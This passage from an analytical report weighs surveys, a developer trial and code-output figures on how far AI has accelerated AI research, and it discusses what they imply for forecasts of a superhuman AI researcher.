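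The agreement with the staff's figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's assumptions could easily give half or twice as much, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a later survey, including what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

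Independent figures are lower, though they concern other people and earlier models. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt even that. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in April that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working 1.6 times as fast as they would without AI, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

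A controlled trial would be more convincing, but trials are getting harder to run. When METR repeated its developer study, it found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR (2026) explains that this is probably too low, because developers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. As AI becomes more useful, a simple trial will increasingly miss the people it helps most.

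Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents have made researchers more than twice as productive, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. He notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption that code is worth as much as before is questionable. A study summarised by AI Forecast Ledger found that coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

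### What the new evidence does to the forecasts

Lifland and colleagues take METR's assessment to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they keep only the simulated futures that match this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. The median is later if they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

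A model that gave such low odds to what happened arguably needs repair before anyone uses it to predict the next step. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. The forecast also depends heavily on the measurement. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of about 1.3, close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Google's own safety report concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end.

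People who expect short timelines can answer that METR's staff, many of whom had not expected a substantial acceleration, saw much more evidence than they could publish and still settled on a factor of about two. Cotra adds that a faster pace could compound, since better models would speed up the work on the next ones. Extending that calculation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls it naive.

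In August 2025 Greenblatt thought that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially once systems had an 80% time horizon of one month, which he expected in about four years. If METR is right, a substantial speed-up arrived after little more than a year. METR had not measured an 80% horizon anywhere near one month by then, so his forecast of the speed-up would have been too late mainly because he overestimated the horizon it required.
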